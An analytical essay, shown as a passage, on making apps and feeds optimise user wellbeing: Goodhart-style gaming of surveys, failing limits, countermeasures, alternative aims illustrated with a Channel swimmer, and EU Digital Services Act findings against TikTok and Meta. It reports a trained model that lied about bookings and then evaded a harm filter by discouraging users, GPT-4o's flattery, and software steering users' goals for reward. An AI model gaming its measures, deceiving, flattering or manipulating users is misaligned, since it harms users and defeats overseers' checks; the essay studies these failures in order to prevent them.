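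Suppose a coaching app can choose when to ask a user how she feels. Her mood varies during the week with a standard deviation (SD) of 10 points out of 100, while scores vary across users with an SD of 20. If the app always asked at the best of five moments, her average answer would rise by nearly 12 points, or 0.58 of the SD across users. That is almost ten times the effect of five extra weeks off Facebook. Even if the app's guesses about her mood correlated at only 0.2 with her actual mood, the rise would be 0.12 SD.

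The score also rises if unhappy users leave, just as it does if they stop answering surveys. If a tenth of users score 30 points below the rest, and an update is so exhausting that half of that tenth delete the app, the average rises by 0.07 SD. Software that tests many variations and keeps whatever raises the average will keep this update, even if nobody intended to drive those users away.

Raising satisfaction by lowering expectations is harder to judge. If an app cuts a user's daily target from 8,000 steps to 3,000, she may report more satisfaction with her progress. A feed could make her more content with her own life by showing her people whose lives are going badly. A hedonist would count either change as a benefit if she felt better from day to day. Other theories might not, because she may only have scaled down her wants. Her life satisfaction score would be the same whether her life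 had improved or she had only come to want less.

The app could also influence her answers. It might congratulate her on a good week just before asking about it, or follow every low rating with six questions about what went wrong, so that she learns to tap 8 to avoid them. A company could have innocent reasons for doing both.

Much of this is preventable if the software that chooses suggestions has no control over the survey. People should set the wording, the timing should be random, and the company should keep surveying everyone who was a user at the start. These rules would not stop the suggestions themselves from lowering users' expectations.

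### How limits fail

Each limit also depends on a measure, so it can fail in the same ways as the objective. And whenever a limit prevents a higher wellbeing score, the optimiser will choose a result exactly at that limit. The best mix of the three coaching programmes, for example, had an average enjoyment of exactly 6 and a gap of exactly 0.06 SD. If the company had chosen 6 as the lowest enjoyment it could tolerate, users would get only that minimum. It should therefore choose a level it would be content to provide permanently.

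Repeated testing can easily let through a version that falls below the limit. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of its app, all with a true enjoyment of 5.9, and measures each with a standard error of 0.1. Each has a 16% chance of scoring at least 6, so there is a 97% chance that at least one will. If the company requires a measured score of 6.16, which includes the safety margin calculated earlier for a single test, the chance that at least one version passes is still about 9%.

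Software can also meet a limit by exploiting what the limit's score fails to measure. If the autonomy score is the share of users who feel free to refuse suggestions, an app could raise it by suggesting only what people were going to do anyway. If the pleasure score is a rating at the end of each session, a feed could raise it by ending every session with a good joke.

Williams and colleagues observed something similar in the booking experiment. They had another AI model remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data, which works much like a constraint. The trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage users from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. More of these conversations got past the filter because they were harder to recognise as harmful.

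A product can also meet a limit on an average while sacrificing a minority, such as the 2% of users whom the model singled out in the therapy experiment. A minimum score for each person would help only if the score reflected manipulation, and a manipulated user may sincerely report that she feels free.

A penalty can fail because it is too small compared with the scores it applies to. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, Facebook cut the scores of posts it considered harmful by 50% to 90% but set no upper limit on how many points a post could earn. A post with 10,000 points would keep 1,000 after the largest cut and still outrank an ordinary post with 200. A side constraint would avoid this problem by removing harmful posts before ranking, though the company would still have to identify them.

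### Countermeasures

A company should keep at least one measure of wellbeing that its software never optimises. For example, the company could train the software on short in-app surveys while an outside organisation sends a full questionnaire to a random sample of current and former users. If the in-app score keeps rising and the questionnaire score doesn't, the company should suspect that the software is raising survey scores without improving wellbeing. The sample would have to be large, because the software's effects on wellbeing are small.

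Facebook's 2018 surveys suggest that independent checks can work, since they revealed a decline in feed quality within months of the launch. But the company waited until 2020 to change the ranking of civic and health posts, so someone must also have the authority to act on a bad result. A held-out measure loses some of its value each time a company uses it to choose between versions. Partnership on AI suggests that any measure may be useful only for a limited time and recommends re-evaluating it continually.

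The company can also limit how hard the software optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works on this approach. In one of them, from 2016, Jessica Taylor proposes choosing at random from, say, the top tenth of a set of ordinary options instead of taking the highest scorer. On average, such a choice can't cause more than ten times the harm of a random choice from the whole set, because the top tenth makes up a tenth of the options, whereas taking the highest scorer has no such limit.

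This protection somewhat reduces the benefit. In the test of 100 rankings, choosing at random from the top ten would raise wellbeing by about 0.0055 SD, compared with 0.008 SD for the winner. The argument is mathematical, and it is reassuring only if the ordinary options are fairly safe.

Filters and safety training have a mixed record. Williams and colleagues found that filtering the training data often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. These examples improved the models' scores on standard tests, which made the models look safer than they were. Williams and colleagues suggest inspecting suspicious conversations in the training data and designing tests specifically for this harmful behaviour.

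People can notice problems that don't show up in the metrics, as some of OpenAI's testers did with GPT-4o. The company has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when trial users like the model. A coaching company could ask experienced coaches to read some of its app's conversations before each release. They should concentrate on users who are lonely, ill or unusually trusting. If such users make up 2% of the total, a random sample of 100 conversations would include only about two of theirs.

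## Should wellbeing be the goal, and who should decide?

A company might do better to aim at something other than wellbeing, even if it could measure wellbeing perfectly and its software never exploited the measure. Suppose Dana asks her coaching app to prepare her to swim the English Channel. She wants to spend nine months training in cold water before dawn, putting on weight and giving up most of her evenings. She now scores 70 out of 100 on the WHO-5 wellbeing questionnaire. The app predicts that the training would lower her score to 62 until the swim, and that it would then return to 70. It also predicts that swimming in a heated pool three times a week instead would raise her score to 73.

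An app that maximises her score recommends the pool. The autonomy limit may stop it from deceiving her or locking her phone, but doesn't require it to help her. The app could meet every limit and still offer only pool sessions.

A defender of the design could blame the measure, since the WHO-5 has no questions about achievement. Adding some might change the app's recommendation. But the company would then have to decide how many points the Channel is worth to Dana, and she knows far more about that than the company does.

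### Serving the user's own goals

The company could instead swap the objective and one of the limits, so that the app pursues whatever the user has asked for and wellbeing becomes a minimum:

maximise Gᵢ(π) subject to wᵢ(π) ≥ w₀

Here Gᵢ is user i's progress towards her stated goal and w₀ is the lowest acceptable wellbeing score. If w₀ is 50, a common cut-off for checking someone for depression, Dana's predicted score of 62 is high enough, so the app writes her training plan.

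This takes much less data than maximising her wellbeing, because the app only has to detect a serious decline. Suppose she completes the questionnaire every two weeks and her scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of four scores then has a standard error of 5. If her wellbeing were still 62, the chance of an average of 48 or lower would be about one in 400. After an average that low, it would be safe to conclude that something had gone wrong, and the app could ask whether she wanted to ease off.

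This approach is weak because people's goals can be vague, borrowed from someone else or out of date. A person who opens a feed on the bus may have no goal at all. The minimum also does little for a user who scores 55 and asks for nothing, although he might reach 75 with some encouragement.

### Informed preferences

Dana may also be mistaken about what she is asking for. She might think the training takes five hours a week when it takes fifteen. An app that served her informed preferences would aim at what she would want if she knew the true figure.

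Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe several approaches that software could take. It could assume that people have stable preferences they are still discovering, correct for their false beliefs, or model what they would conclude after thinking harder.

These methods fail when someone's values change without her becoming better informed. Suppose that after nine months of sea training Dana would rate her new life 9 out of 10 and the heated-pool life 4, while after nine months in the pool she would give the opposite ratings. She would end up glad of whichever plan the app chose, so we can't use her later preferences to decide which plan is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that an app serving only her present preferences may still shift them in undesirable ways. If the app instead combines her past, present and future preferences, someone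 has to decide how much each counts.

The app avoids most of this trouble if it tells her about the fifteen hours and lets her decide, instead of acting on a guess about what she would decide.

### Capabilities

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argue that we should judge how people are doing by their capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be. Sen compares a fasting person with a starving one. Both go hungry, but only the first could choose to eat. Dana's cold mornings are like fasting, because she can stop whenever she likes.

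A coaching app with this aim would be judged by whether the training left her able to do more. She would gain strength and skill in open water, but a serious shoulder injury could stop her from doing other things she values, so the app would plan her training carefully to avoid one. A temporary fall in her mood would matter much less. A company that runs a feed might test whether users can find local news or reach an old friend when they want to.

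This approach handles adaptive preferences well, because the isolated man who wants no company still lacks a capability if he has nobody to call. But usage logs show what people do and little about what they could have done. Someone also has to decide which capabilities matter. Nussbaum offers a list and asks governments to bring everyone up to a threshold on each item, while leaving people free not to use their capabilities. Her version therefore works better as a set of minimums than as something to maximise.

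### Norms that fit the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour the more modest aim of having an AI system follow the norms that suit its role, as we expect a teacher or a travel agent to do. They accept a single score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to weigh one consideration against another. By the same reasoning, a company might use a wellbeing score to decide when to send a bedtime reminder, but not to plan nine months of someone's life.

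One of their reasons concerns software that works across many of a person's goals. Let R(s, c) be the reward for situation s when the user has set goal c. If the software maximises the total over time,

U = Σ R(sₜ, cₜ)

then it gains by steering her towards goals that pay more. Suppose the app earns 8 points a week while Dana pursues the heated-pool goal and 5 while she trains for the Channel. Over 39 weeks, it would gain 117 points by talking her out of the Channel. Letting users set the goal therefore doesn't protect them if the software can influence which goal they set.

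The paper suggests building software that ranks plans only within a given sequence of goals and has no preference between sequences. The app would then look for the best way to train Dana for the Channel and would have no incentive to change her mind. But the paper acknowledges that it is still unclear how to engineer this at scale.

They also expect a good assistant to admit that it is unsure what someone values and, when a choice is hard, to inform the person without claiming to know which option is best. It should let the person's values develop and take account of other people. For Dana, the app would show its forecast, explain that it comes mostly from other users' data, and then write the plan she chose. It would also mention any serious downside for her family.

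This is probably how a good human coach would behave. But a profession's customs can be bad, as when many doctors thought it right to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient. Designers also have no settled role on which to model a social feed, since it combines parts of the work of a newspaper editor, a postman and a party host.

| Aim | What the app does for Dana | What would make it advise against the swim |
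|---|---|---|
| Highest wellbeing score within limits | Recommends the heated pool | A higher predicted score from another plan |
| Her own goal, with a wellbeing minimum | Writes the plan and monitors her score | A score below 50 |
| Informed preferences | Corrects her estimate of the hours | Evidence that she wouldn't want it if she knew the facts |
| Capabilities | Writes the plan with precautions against injury | A serious risk that she would end up able to do less |
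| Norms of a good assistant | Gives its forecast, then writes the plan she chooses | A danger to her or a serious cost to others |

The maximising app serves Dana worst, but it might serve other people who make the same request better. Suppose that out of 100 such users, 70 would give up miserable after three months and 30 would be proud for life. Recommending the pool would spare the 70 that misery, but the 30 would miss out on something they'd always be proud of. An app that wrote the plan but checked in after a fortnight could help the 30 while cutting short the misery of many of the others. For a request like this, a wellbeing minimum with frequent checks is better than a wellbeing objective.

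### Positive Alignment

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen et al., May 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, argues that developers should build AI systems that actively support flourishing as well as follow instructions safely. A system can obey every prohibition and still flatter its users or waste their time. The paper calls work on preventing harm "negative alignment" and compares it to psychology when it studied only mental illness.

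The paper distinguishes "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them act on their longer-term goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals for them. People who want software that only follows their instructions should be able to have it. If Dana asked for an app that holds her to the Channel plan on mornings when she would rather stay in bed, she would be consenting to its guidance. If the app replaced the Channel with the heated pool for her own good, its designers would be imposing their goals on her.

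Laukkonen and colleagues also want many institutions to oversee these systems, so that no single one becomes a "moral chokepoint". They want developers to train widely used models on ethical traditions from many cultures, so that the models don't simply reflect the median view of AI researchers in San Francisco. Communities could then adapt a model to their own values.

The proposal would protect Dana, who knows what she wants and says so, but it is less clear what it offers everyone else. Hardly anyone changes the settings, so nearly everyone gets a default that someone at the company wrote. If many institutions provide oversight, a company might choose to answer to the most lenient one. The researchers say they are not offering a full solution, and that neglected questions include who specifies the values and how users consent.

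### What AI developers tell their models to do

The documents that AI developers publish on how their models should behave come closest to the approach based on roles. In the January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to consider a user's long-term wellbeing as well as her immediate interests. If she wants help with something legal that endangers only herself, they should generally favour her autonomy. In the February 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to voice concern briefly when a request seems to conflict with a user's long-term goals, and then to respect her decision. Under either document, a chatbot should warn Dana about the cold mornings and then help her plan them.

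Such rules state what a developer intends but don't guarantee how its models behave. The same edition of the Model Spec included a rule against sycophancy, yet two months later OpenAI released the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. Neither document sets a target score for users' wellbeing, so an outsider would struggle to show that a model had fallen short.

### The case for a common measure

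A company that lets each user define success is hard to hold to account. If a coaching app reports that 80% of its users reached their goals, it may have helped them or talked them into easier goals. Giving all users the same questionnaire would help distinguish these cases. It would also let a buyer, such as a health service, compare two apps whose users want different things.

People who never open the settings have the most to gain from a common measure of wellbeing. They have not approved any goals for the software, so without such a measure the company will probably optimise for engagement. An independent survey could at least show if the default was making them miserable.

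A company could use a common measure of wellbeing without having its software maximise it. Users' own goals could steer the product, while the company uses a common questionnaire to audit the results and trigger a warning when someone's score falls too far. Keeping the questionnaire out of the software's objective would also help protect it from Goodhart's law. Laukkonen and colleagues themselves call for benchmarks of flourishing, so they could accept a common measure used in this way.

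The argument for making wellbeing the objective is strongest when users have expressed no goal and the software has to choose one. This is usually true of a feed but seldom of a coaching app, which can ask users for their goals.

### Who should choose the measure and the limits?

A company knows its product best but has an interest in which measures and thresholds are chosen. It may pick a measure because the results agree with the metrics it already uses, as former employees claimed Facebook did with its "good for the world" survey. A company should therefore not set its own thresholds in private.

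Clinicians can say which questionnaires are reliable, and at what score or body weight Dana would be in danger. But they aren't trained to judge whether the swim is worth nine months of discomfort. That decision is hers, since she bears most of the burden.

However, users can't settle every question individually. Experts can calculate how much wellbeing users would lose if the app set a higher minimum for enjoyment, but whether the extra enjoyment is worth that loss is a value judgement, and the answer applies to everyone on the app. The same is true of how much inequality to allow, or how far a feed should protect one group when doing so makes another worse off.

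For these shared choices, a company could pay a randomly selected panel of perhaps 60 users and other affected people to study the trade-offs and recommend thresholds. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a similar existing process for AI models, "Collective Constitutional AI", in which members of the public deliberate about the principles a model should follow. A simple vote could still harm minorities. If 90% of a coaching app's users are healthy, a majority might accept a wide gap between healthy users' gains and those of the chronically ill. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the same worry about adding up preferences, and suggest looking for norms that people with different interests could all agree to. A company could apply this by requiring separate approval from the panel's chronically ill members for any limit that affects them.

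A panel that can only advise may change nothing, so the company should have to publish its reasons whenever it rejects a recommendation. Regulators have more power because they can demand internal data and impose fines, and they also answer to elected governments. But they are slow, and a mistake in their rules affects every product, so they are better suited to setting minimum standards and checking the evidence than to choosing each product's objective.

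### What European law requires

The European Union already regulates some of this through its Digital Services Act (DSA), whose strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, these platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks (extract in *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, 2022). The risks include "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being". Platforms must consider how the design of their recommenders affects such risks (copy of the Act in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). Article 35 then requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them.

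On user control, DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* quotes Article 27, which requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language. Platforms that offer options for changing these parameters must let users switch easily at any time. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer, for each recommender, at least one option that does not rely on profiling. EU law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their interests or health.

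A feed that predicted each user's wellbeing would almost certainly count as profiling. A very large platform could run one in Europe, but would also have to offer a version without such predictions, such as a list of recent posts from followed accounts. The coaching app, with 50,000 users, is much too small for Articles 34 and 38 to apply.

### The findings against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission, which enforces these rules, began applying them to addictive design in 2026. On 6 February it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the Act. Nairametrics' *EU rules TikTok’s addictive design breaches law, risks 6% global turnover fine* (2026) reports that the Commission objected to features such as infinite scroll, which puts users on "autopilot". TikTok automatically applies a one-hour daily limit to users aged 13 to 17, but the Commission considered the warnings too easy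 to dismiss. It also said the parental controls require too much time and technical effort from parents.

TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and replied that no single approach to screen time suits everyone. That objection has some merit against a fixed limit for adults, since an hour may be too much for one person and too little for another, but it does not explain why a limit should be so easy to ignore. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the company hoped for a turnover of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

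On 10 July the Commission reached similar preliminary conclusions about Instagram and Facebook. It said that Meta had disregarded information about how long minors use the apps at night, and that Meta's time-management tools did not meaningfully reduce use. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (European Commission, 2026) calls for changes that include switching off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, adding effective screen-time breaks and making the recommender "less engagement-oriented".

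The newest finding concerns how the feed ranks videos. On 6 November, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission objected to "rabbit holes", in which a user who watches videos about sadness or body image is shown more and more of them. Software that treats viewing as a sign of preference tends to do this. A feed trained on satisfaction surveys might too, if sad users found sad videos comforting.

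All three findings are provisional, and the companies can contest them. In Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), Julian Morgan supports action against these features but doubts that the findings would survive in court. The Act never mentions infinite scroll or autoplay, and doesn't define addictive design. In his view, a company could not have worked out from Articles 34 and 35 that it had to switch off autoplay. The Commission could have issued guidelines first, after a public consultation. Morgan notes that the Commission's case against X took about 17 months from preliminary findings to a final decision. At that pace, the February case against TikTok would end in July 2027 and the Meta case in December 2027, before any appeals.

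Wellbeing is just as poorly defined in the Act. Nina Baranowska and Gianclaudio Malgieri propose a test in Verfassungsblog's *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being* (2026). A regulator would look for both "attention abuse", measured by time online and the intensity of what people see and feel, and harm to autonomy, health or social participation. One advantage is that the regulator could act on a loss of control without proving that anyone was clinically addicted. But time online is a weak guide to wellbeing, so the regulator would have to rely mainly on evidence of harm.

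### Reducing harm is a different duty from maximising wellbeing

The Act obliges platforms to assess and reduce serious harm, but not to make anyone's life better. Suppose a new ranking raised the average wellbeing of 50 million European users by 0.03 SD but led 1% of them to use the feed compulsively. A company that maximised average wellbeing would launch the ranking. Under the Act, the company would still have to assess the risk to those 500,000 people and take reasonable steps to reduce it.

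The legal duty therefore works like a minimum standard for wellbeing and leaves the objective open. When the Commission asks for a recommender less oriented towards engagement, it doesn't say what should replace engagement. A platform could choose users' stated goals, a wellbeing score or the order in which friends posted.

There are good reasons for the law to stop there. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that it is easier to agree on what a system should not do than on what it means to flourish. A regulator can also point to evidence of compulsive use at night, but to enforce a duty to maximise wellbeing, it would have to show that another ranking would have made people better off. It could rarely do so, because the effects of ranking are so small. The state would also have to adopt one measure of a good life for everybody, including people like Dana who would rather be cold and miserable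 for nine months.
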